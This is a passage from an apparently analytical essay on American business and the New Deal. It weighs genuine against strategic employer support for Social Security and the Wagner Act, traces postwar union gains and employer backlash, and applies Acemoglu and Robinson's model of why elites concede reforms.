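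Domhoff disputes that the corporate moderates wanted the Clark amendment at all. In February 1935, Industrial Relations Counselors told its clients that a federal pension plus a smaller company one would probably cost them less than their existing plans. The same month, Brown reported that personnel managers at U.S. Steel, AT&T, DuPont and several other companies had little interest in opting out. After the Act passed, another researcher, Rainard Robbins, asked executives about the amendment, and 13 of the 17 who knew its details opposed it. Folsom supported it at first but had changed his mind by December 1935, when he realized how much trouble it would be to transfer money for every worker who left.

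This is good evidence that many large companies didn't want the exemption, although Standard Oil of Ohio had been a client of the same consulting firm and still appeared on the list of supporters. It is much weaker evidence that they wanted the law. A company may turn down an exemption just because it expects joining the federal system to be cheaper. Hacker and Pierson themselves think many employers lost interest once they saw how closely the government would regulate exempt plans.

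### Why business was weak in 1935

Hacker and Pierson argue that even the few executives who influenced the bill had influence only because business as a whole had lost the power to stop it. They attribute this loss partly to the collapse of investment, but more to the move of social policy from the states to Washington. State and local tax revenue fell from $6.8 billion in 1930 to $5.7 billion in 1932, and governors who might once have resisted losing control of social policy had to ask for federal help.

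It is less certain that the fall in investment weakened business, and the elections and the move to Washington explain that weakness better. A government in a slump wants firms to start investing again and may try harder to please them. Paster cites a study of 16 rich democracies which found that low investment led to cuts in corporate taxes. The effect was small, but it was larger during economic crises. Business kept some structural power in 1935. Treasury officials worried that social insurance would alarm employers, and Witte says such worries influenced the decision to phase in payroll taxes over three years.

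Domhoff also questions how much the executives had to fear from other plans. The Townsend clubs had barely spread beyond California when the experts were drafting old-age insurance. That is a reasonable objection to treating Townsend as the main threat. But Lund was talking about unemployment insurance, which Townsend's plan didn't cover, and the 1934 strikes and a hostile Congress gave employers enough other reasons to compromise.

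Hacker and Pierson find little direct evidence for Swenson's claim that reformers designed the law to win over business later. Witte did warn that "violent opposition" from employers or unions would probably cause trouble in future. But in the same statement he said that Congress could probably pass unemployment insurance "whether a single employer is for it or not". This doesn't refute Swenson, who is mainly interested in how reforms survive after they pass. Witte also admitted that the cabinet committee paid little attention to how old-age insurance would affect existing company pensions. This is more damaging to Swenson's claim, because reformers who were counting on companies with pensions to support the law later would surely have looked into that.

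### The break of May 1935

The Chamber of Commerce stayed open to Social Security longer than the National Association of Manufacturers did. In March 1935 one of the Chamber's committees endorsed the bill and even preferred the subsidy plan. But at the annual meeting in early May, members rejected Harriman's approach and passed resolutions against much of the New Deal, including Social Security. Domhoff thinks that anger over the Wagner Act, which was close to passing, had spread to the Social Security bill.

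The Business Advisory Council responded by sending about 20 people to the White House to show support for Roosevelt. Harriman was among them, along with the head of Chase National Bank, partners from Goldman Sachs and Brown Brothers Harriman, and senior executives from Procter & Gamble and U.S. Rubber. So more than five executives were willing to back Social Security in public. It is harder to know how many meant it, since Lund had accused the council of supporting things it didn't believe in.

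One document comes close to showing that business advisers thought sharing would protect the economic system. On August 23, nine days after Roosevelt signed the Act, Industrial Relations Counselors told its clients that the program would increase purchasing power and "act as a shock absorber for our economic system". Its earlier memos had dealt mostly with costs, administration and competition between states. The firm may have believed this all along, but it was also reassuring clients about a law they could no longer stop.

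### The Liberty League and the 1936 election

Other wealthy people organized against Roosevelt. In August 1934 members of the du Pont family and several conservative Democrats, including the former presidential candidate Al Smith, founded the American Liberty League. Alfred Sloan, the president of General Motors, also backed it. The League argued that the New Deal threatened property rights and the Constitution. In September 1935 its committee of 58 lawyers declared the Wagner Act unconstitutional, which gave employers another reason to ignore the law.

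The du Ponts' role is also a reason to interpret the evidence on the Clark amendment carefully. DuPont's personnel managers had little interest in opting out of federal pensions, while members of the family that controlled the company were funding a campaign against the New Deal.

Paster cites a 1991 study by the sociologist Michael Allen, which found that about four in five of the major capitalists who gave money in the 1936 presidential campaign gave to the Republicans. These donors may have been angrier about taxes or unions than about pensions, and the study doesn't show what people who gave nothing thought. Still, it would be odd for so many of the richest donors to back the New Deal's opponents if it had mainly served big business. The other fifth is consistent with the minority that Ferguson and Domhoff describe.

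### Paster's verdict

Paster reviews the dispute and mostly sides with Hacker and Pierson, as he did in earlier work. He accepts that firms with generous company benefits had a genuine interest in public programs. The Depression had made those benefits hard to afford, and public programs let the firms cut back while their rivals had to start paying. But these firms were a minority in unusual circumstances. Strategic support is much more common in the other countries and periods he examines. He also reports the critics' complaint that business-centered accounts rest on the implausible assumption that the reforms would have failed or been smaller without the executives' help.

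Paster mentions one account in which ideas persuaded business leaders. The political scientist Sascha Münnich argues that new thinking about cooperation between business and government spread among some executives during the 1920s and made unemployment insurance seem desirable. In Münnich's view, the Depression alone can't explain their choice, because experts were discussing other solutions too. Swope is the best candidate for an executive persuaded this way, but he was still warning against government help in the early 1930s, so the Depression must have been at least part of what changed his mind.

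Cost is the simpler explanation for Teagle and the Rockefeller experts, who came to prefer federal pensions when company pensions became too expensive. Their preference was still genuine, because they would probably have wanted the program even without protests or a hostile Congress, but it doesn't mean they had become more willing to share.

### Who supported which law

| Person or body | Recovery act, 1933 | Wagner Act, 1935 | Social Security Act, 1935 |
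|---|---|---|---|
| Gerard Swope | Genuine support | Opposition, with the Business Advisory Council | Genuine support |
| Walter Teagle | Genuine support | Opposition, with the Business Advisory Council | Probably genuine support for pensions |
| Marion Folsom | – | – | Mostly strategic support |
| Henry Harriman | Genuine support | Opposition | Strategic support |
| Business Advisory Council | – | Opposition | Some genuine support, more of it strategic |
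| Industrial Relations Counselors | – | – | Genuine support for pensions; strategic support for the unemployment plan |
| Chamber of Commerce | Genuine support for price-fixing | Opposition | Strategic support, then opposition from May 1935 |
| National Association of Manufacturers | Support for price-fixing, opposition to union rights | Opposition | Opposition |
| American Liberty League | Not yet founded | Opposition | Opposition |

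Folsom is the hardest to classify as persuaded or unpersuaded. He believed in unemployment insurance enough to try it at Kodak, but he preferred company plans, thought the federal law was inevitable and at first wanted an exemption from its pension program. Teagle's position is also uncertain, because most of the evidence comes from the experts who worked with him.

Business also split over the farm program. Harriman had promoted payments to farmers before Roosevelt took office, since farmers with money would buy manufactured goods. The processors whose taxes funded those payments objected, and a cotton company's receivers brought the case that ended the tax. The 1935 tax increase had no organized business support. By contrast, the northern employers who backed the 1938 minimum wage law fit Swenson's account well, since the law raised their southern rivals' costs.

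## Did business come to accept the reforms, and did they work?

By 1950 most large employers had stopped fighting Social Security and were building their own pensions on top of it. They never accepted the Wagner Act in the same way. Congress cut back union power in 1947 at their urging, and in the 1970s many corporate moderates turned against unions too. The New Deal gave millions of people work, but mass unemployment ended only with the Second World War. The unions it protected reduced inequality, though they grew to full strength during the war.

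### Pensions on top of pensions

Insurance companies quickly saw the Social Security Act as an opportunity. Klein (2004) reports in *The Politics of Economic Security* that within a year of the act, an executive at Equitable Life was crediting it with making the nation "security conscious". Insurers told their agents to stress that the federal pension would cover only bare subsistence, and they marketed group policies to employers as "supplemental social security".

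Prices rose sharply in the 1940s, but Congress didn't raise federal pension benefits to match until 1950. McCarthy (2014), in *Political Mediation and American Old-Age Security Exceptionalism*, reports that business leaders at a 1947 Chamber of Commerce conference agreed that a retired hourly worker couldn't make ends meet on the federal pension. A small public pension left room for a private one, which a company could use to keep its workers loyal. Private plans covered 3.8 million employees in 1940 and 21.6 million in 1960.

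In 1942 a group of corporate moderates, including Paul Hoffman of Studebaker and Marion Folsom of Kodak, founded the Committee for Economic Development to plan for jobs after the war. In 1947 the committee proposed setting tax rates so that the budget would balance when employment was high, and accepting a deficit in a recession. The plan gave the government a part in preventing slumps but left decisions about investment and production to companies. Folsom later ran the federal department in charge of Social Security under a Republican president, Dwight Eisenhower.

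### What the Taft-Hartley Act took from unions

About 4.6 million workers went on strike in 1946, more than in any earlier year. The coal miners alarmed employers most because they wanted a union-controlled health and retirement fund. When the mine owners refused, President Harry Truman seized the mines, and his interior secretary signed a contract that gave the union control of two of the fund's three trustees. The owners had to pay into the fund for every ton of coal. The National Association of Manufacturers complained that such plans drove "a wedge" between workers and their employer. The auto workers soon asked for a similar fund, worth 3 percent of pay.

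Business groups had been circulating plans to revise the Wagner Act since the early 1940s. In November 1946 the Republicans won both houses of Congress, and the following June they and most southern Democrats passed the Taft-Hartley Act over Truman's veto.

| Union power | Change under the Taft-Hartley Act |
|---|---|
| Closed shop (hiring union members only) | Banned |
| Union shop, where new workers must join after they are hired | Allowed, unless a state bans it with a "right-to-work" law |
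| Secondary boycott, which puts pressure on a company through its suppliers or customers | Banned |
| Unions of foremen and other supervisors | Employers no longer have to recognize them |
| Sole control of benefit funds that employers pay for | Employers must have an equal share in running them |
| Strikes that threaten national health or safety | The president can ask a court to halt them for up to 80 days |
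| Spending union funds on federal elections | Banned |
| Communist officers | Officers must swear they are not Communists, or the union can't use the labor board |

Employers didn't get everything they asked for. Congress refused to ban industry-wide bargaining, and it rejected a proposal from Charles Wilson, the president of General Motors, to exclude pensions from bargaining. It also kept the basic rights in the Wagner Act, including board elections and the employer's duty to negotiate.

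The act's effect on membership is hard to measure. The share of workers in unions held up until the mid-1950s, so the act caused no immediate collapse. *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (Farber, Herbst and colleagues, 2021) found no robust effect of right-to-work laws on membership. The act probably did more to stop unions from expanding into new places and kinds of work than to shrink them where they were already strong.

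### The General Motors contract of 1950

Employers still hoped to keep pensions under their own control. Inland Steel refused to negotiate over its plan, and in April 1948 the labor board ruled that it had to. The Supreme Court let the ruling stand a year later, but the big steel companies still refused to bargain over pensions. In September 1949 a board appointed by Truman recommended that the companies pay for pensions. They held out until Ford agreed to pensions for its own workers, then gave in one by one, starting with Bethlehem Steel. McCarthy cites a survey of contracts that came up for renewal that year. Before the recommendation, 47 percent of new contracts improved benefits, compared with 96 percent afterwards. The National Association of Manufacturers acknowledged that compulsory bargaining over pensions was "now a fact".

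McCarthy thinks Truman intervened because the industrial unions had campaigned for him. He points out that Truman gave no such help to striking farm workers in California, whose union federation had not endorsed him. But farm workers had no rights under the Wagner Act for the board to enforce, which weakens the comparison.

Ford agreed in 1949 to guarantee retired workers $100 a month, including what they got from Social Security. If Congress raised a worker's federal pension from $40 to $70, Ford's share would fall from $60 to $30. Large employers with contracts like this had a reason to want higher federal benefits, and in 1950 Congress raised them by an average of about 77 percent. Most of that increase only made up for a decade of inflation.

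In May 1950, General Motors and the auto workers signed a five-year contract that became known as the Treaty of Detroit. It provided pensions, half the cost of health insurance, raises to match the cost of living, and another 4 cents an hour each year as the workers' share of rising productivity. In return, the company got five years of labor peace and was largely free to run its plants as it chose. *Fortune* judged that General Motors may have paid a billion dollars for peace but had got a bargain.

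Klein stresses that the union had to give up its own program, with health centers and benefits that didn't depend on one employer. General Motors had become willing to pay workers much more, but it was no more willing to share control. It wouldn't let the union help choose or run the insurance plan, or even see the financial terms. Across the country, employers ran 91 percent of benefit plans by the mid-1950s, and unions ran about 2 percent.

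Many other companies didn't accept even that much. According to Klein, medium-sized firms in competitive markets, southern textile companies and California growers kept campaigning to end the duty to bargain over benefits. Even among the largest firms, she sees only an acceptance of unions "for the moment" rather than a lasting social compact.

### The turn of the 1970s

That acceptance faded as growth slowed and foreign competition increased. In 1971 Lewis Powell, a corporate lawyer who soon joined the Supreme Court, urged the Chamber of Commerce to organize business for a long political fight. The next year, chief executives of the largest companies formed the Business Roundtable to lobby in person. The number of corporate political action committees, which collect campaign money from executives and shareholders, rose from 89 in 1974 to about 1,200 in 1980.

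The clearest test of whether business had accepted the reforms came in 1978, when unions backed a bill for faster labor board elections and heavier penalties for companies that fired union supporters. The bill had passed the House, but it died in the Senate when supporters fell two votes short of ending a filibuster. The Business Roundtable lobbied against it, although many of its members had dealt with unions for decades. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan fired more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers. The top income tax rate fell from 70 percent in 1980 to 28 percent in 1988.

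Conservative companies had opposed the New Deal all along. Paster finds the change among previously moderate firms, and links it to tougher cost competition and the growing ease of moving capital abroad, which gave companies more structural power and less need to compromise. General Motors could pass its labor costs on to car buyers in 1950, when it had few foreign rivals, but that was much harder by 1980. Its executives' view of unions may not have changed at all, only what unions cost the company. Paster also finds that employers in Sweden, Germany and France, but not Austria, became more hostile to public spending in these years, though less so than in the United States.

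### Why Social Security fared better than the Wagner Act

Social Security was cheap at first, with employers and workers each paying a 1 percent payroll tax for pensions until 1950. By 1980 the rate had risen to about 5 percent each, including disability insurance. Neither business federation was seriously campaigning for repeal even then, so low cost can't fully explain why business accepted the program.

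Competition between firms explains more. The payroll tax also applied to a company's rivals, but a union contract might raise costs at that company alone. EPI's *Where are the employers?* argues that this makes American labor relations unusually hostile, because most bargaining is done company by company or plant by plant. In Germany, employers' associations negotiate for whole industries, and Paster finds that German employers fully supported collective bargaining in the decades after the war. Industry-wide bargaining would have spread the cost more evenly in the United States too, but American employers asked Congress in the 1940s to ban it, evidently because they feared stronger unions more than uneven costs.

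Employers' conduct from 1946 to 1950 suggests that they cared most about their authority. They resisted the miners' fund because the union would run it, and steel companies that already provided benefits refused to negotiate over them. Social Security cost employers money but gave workers no right to challenge managers.

That explains why employers wanted to weaken the Wagner Act, but the Act was also easier to weaken than Social Security. A company couldn't leave Social Security on its own, but it could defeat a union at its own plant or build the next plant in a state where unions were weak. Each time one did, fewer workers had a reason to defend the law. Meanwhile, the number of people receiving Social Security benefits grew from about 220,000 in 1940 to 35 million in 1980. In 1954 Eisenhower wrote to his brother that any party that tried to abolish the program would never be heard of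 again. When Reagan proposed cutting benefits for early retirees in 1981, the Senate voted 96 to 0 against the idea. Employers may have come to value Social Security, but given its support among voters, few would have opposed it openly even if they hadn't.

### Did the New Deal end unemployment?

Whether the reforms worked depends partly on whether people with WPA jobs count as employed. The economist Stanley Lebergott, whose unemployment figures were long the standard, counted relief workers as unemployed. In 1976 Michael Darby recalculated the figures with relief workers counted as employed.

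| Year | Unemployment, relief workers counted as unemployed | Unemployment, relief workers counted as employed |
|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 24.9% | 20.6% |
| 1934 | 21.7% | 16.0% |
| 1935 | 20.1% | 14.2% |
| 1936 | 16.9% | 9.9% |
| 1937 | 14.3% | 9.1% |
| 1938 | 19.0% | 12.5% |
| 1939 | 17.2% | 11.3% |
| 1940 | 14.6% | 9.5% |
| 1944 | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Lebergott's figures better show whether ordinary employers were hiring again, while Darby's better show how many people had no work at all. By Darby's count, unemployment fell by more than half between 1933 and 1937. By either count, it was still very high in 1940, after a recession that followed cuts in federal spending and tighter rules on bank reserves.

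The reforms don't deserve all the credit for the recovery. Many economists give most of it to the growth of the money supply after Roosevelt took the dollar off gold in 1933. Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian argue that the New Deal slowed the recovery, because industry codes and stronger unions kept prices and wages too high for employers to hire more people. They blame these policies for about 60 percent of the gap between output and its earlier trend. Other economists reply that after years of falling prices, a policy that made people expect prices to rise would have encouraged them to spend. The dispute is unresolved, but even on the favorable view, the work programs did more to support people who were out of work than to end unemployment.

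The war ended the Depression. Military orders kept factories busy, and about 12 million people were serving in the armed forces by 1945. No New Deal program had come close to this level of spending.

### How the war changed taxes and wages

The war also changed taxation far more than the 1935 Revenue Act had. The number of Americans who owed income tax rose from about 4 million in 1939 to more than 42 million in 1945. The top rate reached 94 percent and was still 91 percent in the early 1960s. The heavy taxes on high incomes that people associate with the New Deal were largely wartime taxes that Congress kept.

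Top incomes followed the same timing. Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez estimate that the richest tenth of Americans received around 45 percent of income from the mid-1920s until 1940, so the New Deal's first seven years barely reduced their share. It then fell to about 33 percent within four years and stayed near that level until the 1970s. According to The Nation's *There Is Power in a Union*, the richest 1 percent received about 9 percent of income between 1940 and 1980, and about twice that in the 1920s and in recent years.

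The National War Labor Board caused some of the wartime change by controlling wages and allowing raises more readily for low-paid workers. But those controls ended soon after the war, and wages stayed more equal for another generation. Unions could explain why, and both the New Deal and the war contributed to their growth.

### How much did unions reduce inequality?

Researchers long struggled to answer this because the government didn't regularly ask people about union membership until 1973. Farber and colleagues filled the gap with more than 500 opinion surveys, covering about 980,000 households from 1936 to 1986. Most were by Gallup, which had often asked whether anyone in the household belonged to a union.

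They found that union households had incomes 10 to 20 percent higher than similar households without a union member throughout the period. The advantage was larger for people with less schooling, who were the most likely to be in unions in the 1950s and 1960s. In *Unions, Workers, and Wages at the Peak of the American Labor Movement*, Callaway and Collins (2017) found the same pattern in several cities around 1950, with the largest gains for low-paid and Black workers. Unions that raise pay near the bottom narrow the gap between those workers and everyone else.

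Farber and colleagues then estimated how much of the change in inequality unions could explain. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all households have the same income and 1 when one household has all the income.

| Method | Share of the fall in inequality, 1936–1968 | Share of the rise, 1968–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate incomes if union households earned the same as similar non-union ones | About 24% | About 10% |
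| Compare national union membership and inequality over time | 35% | 21% |
| Compare changes between states | 14–17% | 12–15% |

Each method has a weakness. The household calculation omits any effect on non-union workers, whose employers may have raised wages to keep a union out. The national comparison may attribute to unions the effects of other simultaneous changes, and Farber and colleagues treat it as an upper limit. Comparing states removes the effects of changes that affected the whole country equally, but unions may have grown in states where inequality was about to fall anyway.

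To deal with that problem, Farber and colleagues used two bursts of federal support for unions that affected some states much more than others. For the Wagner Act, they measured how many members unions gained in each state from board elections and large recognition strikes between 1935 and 1938. For the war, they used the value of each state's defense contracts, because contractors had to enroll new workers in the union by default and deduct their dues. Across both bursts, a 10-percentage-point rise in union membership cut the income share of the richest tenth by 6.2 points and raised the labor share by 3.3 points.

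When they analyzed the Wagner Act burst alone, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The wartime estimate was clearer, but war production might have reduced inequality without any help from unions. The Korean War provides a check because defense money went largely to the same states, but the government no longer required contractors to support unions. Neither union membership nor inequality changed in step with those contracts. This is good evidence that requiring contractors to support unions mattered more than the spending itself.

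Collins and Niemesh (2018), in *Unions and the Great Compression of Wage Inequality in the United States*, reach a similar result with a different method. They compared local labor markets and found that wage inequality fell more between 1940 and 1960 in places where the existing industries were the kind that unions later organized. Firms leaving these places don't seem to explain the difference.

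In the Gallup surveys, between 11 and 15 percent of households had a union member from 1937 to 1940, and the share roughly doubled during the war. The Wagner Act got unions into the largest companies, and wartime rules then brought in many more members. Those gains have mostly disappeared. According to The Journalist's Resource, about 11 percent of workers belonged to a union in 2020. The rate was 35 percent in the public sector but only 6 percent in private companies.

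### Was the whole period an exception?

*The Long Exception* (Cowie and Salvatore, 2008) described the New Deal as an aberration that the Depression had made possible. In *Reframing the New Deal* (2016), the historian Jefferson Cowie argues that the 1930s to the 1970s were the only period when the government systematically, though far from consistently, used its power for the economic interests of ordinary workers. He thinks this took a rare set of conditions. The country faced a severe economic crisis and then a world war. A 1924 law had cut immigration, which reduced conflict between native-born and immigrant workers, and fights over religion and culture had died down. The individualism that makes Americans suspicious of government was weaker than usual, and white southerners supported reforms that left out most Black workers. Cowie concludes that the New Deal is a poor model for reviving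 the labor movement.

His best evidence is that Democratic administrations from Truman's to Barack Obama's tried and failed to strengthen labor law. In *History, Complexity, and Politics* (2008), a reply to five critics, Cowie and Salvatore said the critics largely agreed that the New Deal order had rested on exceptional and unstable circumstances.

Individualism is the most disputed part of the argument. Phelps (2017) challenges it in *Taking Exception*, an interview with Cowie, by pointing to Medicare and to George W. Bush's failure to privatize Social Security even with a Republican Congress. Cowie answers that culture works like loaded dice, making some outcomes likelier without guaranteeing them. Phelps also argues that strikes and radical movements forced the reforms of 1935, so the lesson should be how much organizing can achieve. Cowie replies that the left is always there, so its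 presence doesn't explain why it won so much only once.

Cowie's thesis fits the history of unions much better than that of Social Security, which kept growing after the 1970s. A general American dislike of collective action can't easily explain this difference, and it can't explain why employers in Sweden and Germany became more hostile to the welfare state at about the same time. Low immigration may have helped, but it didn't stop unions from losing members in the 1920s or Congress from passing the Taft-Hartley Act in 1947.

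The Depression and the Second World War are much stronger explanations. Farber and colleagues find that almost all the growth in union membership came in two short periods, just after the Wagner Act and during the war, which supports Cowie's view that such opportunities are rare. But the Korean War brought another large mobilization only five years after the last one, and unions gained nothing comparable from it because the government had stopped using its contracts to help them.

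## When does it pay an elite to concede?

If openings like the 1930s are rare and short, an elite that concedes during one can try to reverse the reform afterwards, and the people it is trying to satisfy know this. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) used this problem to explain why nineteenth-century rulers gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them. In their account, the rulers would rather have bought off a revolt with money, but nobody had reason to believe the payments would continue. Their model explains parts of the New Deal, especially the moments when a strike forced an employer to decide, and helps explain why many elites choose repression.

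### What it costs to avoid a revolt

Acemoglu's lecture notes, *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (2026), give the model in full. A small elite holds power and sets taxes, and everyone else has no vote. From time to time the majority organizes, and if it revolts then, it always wins. The fighting permanently destroys part of the economy. The majority shares what is left equally, and the elite gets nothing.

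| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ȳ | Average income per person | 100 |
| δ | The elite's share of the population | 0.1 |
| θ | The elite's share of total income | 0.5 |
| μ | Share of output that a revolt destroys | 0.4 |
| τ | Tax rate on all incomes, with the revenue shared equally | To be found |
| C(τ) | Cost of taxation, as a share of average income | 0, for simplicity |
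| β | Discount factor, or what a dollar next period is worth now | 0.9 |
| q | Probability that the majority can revolt in a given period | 0.25, then 0.1 |
| κ | Share of income that repression costs while it lasts | To be found |

With these made-up numbers, each member of the elite earns θȳ/δ, or 500. Everyone else earns (1 − θ)ȳ/(1 − δ), or about 55.6. A revolt would leave 60 percent of output for 90 percent of the people, which is (1 − μ)ȳ/(1 − δ), or about 66.7 each, so the majority would gain by revolting. In general, the majority gains when θ is greater than μ, that is, when the elite's share of income is larger than the share of output the revolt would destroy.

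Suppose the elite offers a permanent tax of 25 percent. An ordinary person pays about 13.9 and gets back 25, ending up with 66.7, the same as after a revolt. A member of the elite pays 125 and gets back 25, and ends up with 400. The elite loses a fifth of its income under the tax but would lose all of it in a revolt.

### Why the majority may refuse the money

The elite can't make the tax permanent just by announcing it. Once the majority can no longer organize, the elite does best by cutting the tax to zero. This is the commitment problem. A promise is hard to believe when the side making it can break it once the pressure has passed. A majority that foresees this will count only the payments it expects to receive while it can revolt.

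Those payments are worth much less than a permanent tax. When people look ahead from a period of threat, that period and later ones like it make up 1 − β(1 − q) of the value of the whole future. With β at 0.9 and q at 0.25, this comes to 0.325, or about a third. The tax must therefore be about three times as high to be worth as much, and 25 percent divided by 0.325 is about 77 percent. Acemoglu's equation for the tax gives the same answer when C(τ) is zero:

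μ = θ − (1 − β(1 − q)) × τ × (θ − δ)

If q is only 0.1, threat periods make up 19 percent of the future's value, and the tax would have to be 132 percent, which is impossible. In this example, no tax is enough if the threat returns less often than about once in six periods. A majority that can seldom organize is the hardest to buy off, because it may not get another chance for a long time. To avoid both revolt and repression, the elite then has to hand over lasting power. For Acemoglu and Robinson this means the vote, which lets the majority set taxes in quiet periods too.

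The elite's choice isn't always clear. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) corrected their original result, and Acemoglu's current version includes a range of cases where a tax would almost satisfy the majority. In these cases, people who expect to get the vote the next time they threaten revolt have less reason to revolt now, which tempts the elite to wait. The elite then extends the vote only some of the time, and revolutions sometimes happen.

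The 77 percent figure also depends on assuming that the majority respond only to present conditions and never punish a broken promise. Suppose instead that they would revolt at the next opportunity if the elite stopped paying. With q at 0.1, a steady 25 percent tax leaves each member of the elite with 400 a period, worth 4,000 in total at the same discount factor. Stopping the payments would bring 500 a period until the next threat and nothing afterwards, worth only about 2,630, so the elite would do better to keep paying. Acemoglu finds that promises of this kind allow more redistribution, though what the elite can credibly promise is still limited. Such promises also work only if the majority can punish a breach years later, which is easier with an organization that survives the quiet periods.

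### When repression is cheaper

The elite can also repress. In Acemoglu's model, repression always prevents a revolt, but it costs everyone a share κ of their income while it lasts. With q at 0.25, the 77 percent tax costs an elite member about 308 of his income of 500, net of what he gets back. That is about 62 percent, so he is better off repressing unless κ is above about 0.62.

With q at 0.1, repression looks even better to the elite. The mildest lasting concession, a permanent 25 percent tax, would cost the elite 20 percent of its income forever. Repression would cost it something only in threat periods, which make up 19 percent of the future's value, so even losing all its income in those periods would cost it slightly less than the tax. Giving the majority the vote would cost the elite even more than the tax, because if taxes had no costs, the majority would vote to share all income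 equally.

Greater inequality makes repression more attractive to elites, since a poorer majority would vote for higher taxes. But when incomes are fairly equal, the majority would gain too little from a revolt to pose a threat. Acemoglu therefore expects elites to concede democracy mainly at intermediate levels of inequality.

Repression doesn't always work in practice. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, Acemoglu and Robinson contrast El Salvador, where elites eventually gave up mass repression and conceded democracy, with Cuba and Nicaragua, where elites fought until revolutions overthrew them. An elite that knows it might lose would find repression less attractive than this simple model implies.

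### How well do the 1930s fit?

By the 1930s, the United States was already a democracy for most white people. White men had been able to vote in every state since the late 1840s, so elites outside the South had no general right to vote left to concede. The model also implies that the majority should have voted for much more redistribution long before 1933. Hacker and Pierson describe one reason it didn't, which is that business had structural power over the states. The same puzzle appears in other democracies. Acemoglu cites his work with three colleagues, which found that democracies collect more taxes but have little or no effect on inequality.

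In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that people give up less by revolting in a recession, so in their model an event like the Depression can make revolt temporarily worthwhile. If the elite was the richest tenth of Americans, who received about 45 percent of income, a revolt would have left everyone else better off if it destroyed less than 45 percent of output. But this calculation leaves out the risk of failing and being shot, and very few Americans were trying to start a revolution.

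People at the time disagreed about how close the United States was to revolution, and historians still do. The warnings that Congress heard from the Farm Bureau and Chicago's mayor are weak evidence, because both were asking for money and had reason to exaggerate. Goldfield thinks the fear of revolution was real enough to drive the Wagner Act, but Roosevelt's behavior counts against this view.

Rasmussen and Knutsen argue in *Reforming to Survive* (2022) that a threat of revolution is credible only if a group has the power to revolt and wants to, and the elite receives clear signs of both. By this standard, the threat from American strikers in 1934 was weak, because although they had some power and were visible, most wanted higher pay and recognition for their unions.

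Employers and politicians had more ordinary losses to fear. In their book, Acemoglu and Robinson also count strikes and riots as threats, and a strike can force a concession without threatening the whole system. General Motors, for example, needed its Flint plants running again. Automation could weaken that kind of pressure. Myron Taylor of U.S. Steel weighed conceding against resisting, much as the elite does in the model.

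The laws fit the model less well. In the model, the people who decide to concede are the ones who give something up. In 1935, employers would have to give something up, but they had lost control of Congress and could not make the decision. Roosevelt and the Democrats made it, and they risked losing the next election. The model is therefore better at explaining why some employers stopped resisting after 1937 than why the Wagner Act passed.

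### Were union rights and pensions commitments?

Section 7(a) of the recovery act was a promise that employers could break with few consequences, and most of them did. The Wagner Act was closer to a real commitment, because its labor board helped unions survive between strike waves. This raised q in the model, because workers who are already organized can threaten to strike again sooner.

But Congress could amend the act, and in 1947 it did. A second model by Acemoglu and Robinson helps explain how this happens. In the model, a small elite can spend money on lobbying or other means to get its way. When citizens gain formal power, the elite spends more to compensate, because each of its few members has a lot at stake. In the simplest version, the extra spending completely cancels the citizens' gain. Citizens keep some of the gain if democracy limits what the elite can do with its money.

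The growth of business lobbying in the 1970s looks a lot like this, and unions lost ground in the years that followed. But the same lobbyists didn't manage to cut Social Security much, so complete cancellation is too strong a prediction.

Old-age insurance is harder for the original model to explain. In 1935 the government promised to start paying monthly pensions in 1942, years after the emergency would probably be over. Under the model, people have little reason to trust such a promise, yet Congress kept it and started the payments earlier than planned.

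Rasmussen and Knutsen think social programs can serve as commitments even when nobody gains new voting rights. Starting a program costs a lot, so abolishing it later saves less than never starting it would have. Abolition also gives everyone who would lose money an obvious reason to protest together. Contributions strengthen this effect, because workers who have paid a tax for their pensions feel entitled to them. Roosevelt later defended the payroll tax on these grounds, saying it would stop politicians from scrapping the program.

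This explains why the Senate rejected Reagan's benefit cuts in 1981 better than it explains how the program survived its first few years, when few people were receiving checks. The large Democratic majorities elected in 1936 probably protected it then. Voters can punish a broken promise without revolting, so the commitment problem is less severe in a democracy than in a country where people can't vote.

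Work relief was much more like the temporary tax. The last of the job programs ended during the war, when few people needed them, and nothing was left in place for the next time jobs disappeared.

### Fear of Bolshevism and the eight-hour day

To test whether fear of revolution leads to reform in general, Rasmussen and Knutsen use the founding of the Communist International, or Comintern, after the Bolsheviks took power in Russia. In January 1919 Trotsky invited selected radical parties and unions to its first meeting in Moscow. Rasmussen and Knutsen treat an invitation as a sign that a country's elite had reason to fear revolution. They compare countries by how many hours a week factories could legally work their employees before overtime rules applied, and assume 72 hours for countries without such a law.

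Across 87 countries, the legal working week in 1919 was 10.8 hours shorter where a group had been on Trotsky's list of invitees. The gap was three hours in 1916, six in 1917 and twelve in 1919, and it was still three to five hours in 1989. When Rasmussen and Knutsen tested false, earlier invitation dates, they found no significant effect. By 1925, invited countries also had roughly one and a half to two and a half more social programs covering industrial workers.

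The size of the effect on hours is uncertain because countries without a law are assumed to have had a 72-hour week. A country that passed its first law in 1919 and set a 48-hour week counts as having cut 24 hours, even if its factories were already working less than 72. Comparing only whether countries passed a law reducing hours in 1919 avoids this problem, and invited countries were about 40 percentage points more likely to do so.

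Trotsky may also have chosen countries where workers were already strong enough to win reforms. Rasmussen and Knutsen try to address this by predicting the invitations from an antiwar declaration that some radical groups had signed in 1915, and the estimated effect gets larger. But workers may also have already been stronger in the countries where those groups were based. In one check, the effect outside Europe was not statistically significant, so the finding may not apply far beyond Europe.

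Norway gives better evidence of what elites were thinking. Its parliament had repeatedly voted down an eight-hour day before radicals took over the Labor Party in 1918 and brought it into the Comintern. In 1919 parliament passed the eight-hour day unanimously. Rasmussen and Knutsen's *Bolshevik Origins of Social Policies* quotes the head of the main employers' federation as saying that employers would have to abandon some of their old principles. The conservative politician Fredrik Stang wrote that "the choice is between electoral reform or revolution and civil war", and parliament soon adopted a voting system that gave the socialists a fairer share of seats.

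In 1923 a Conservative minister in Norway defended old-age pensions as "policy aimed at the preservation of society". Few American executives in 1935 spoke so directly about sharing to preserve the system. The Norwegian reforms were still concessions, because the country's leaders had long opposed them and changed course only under threat. Those leaders also repressed the radicals while using reforms to strengthen the moderates.

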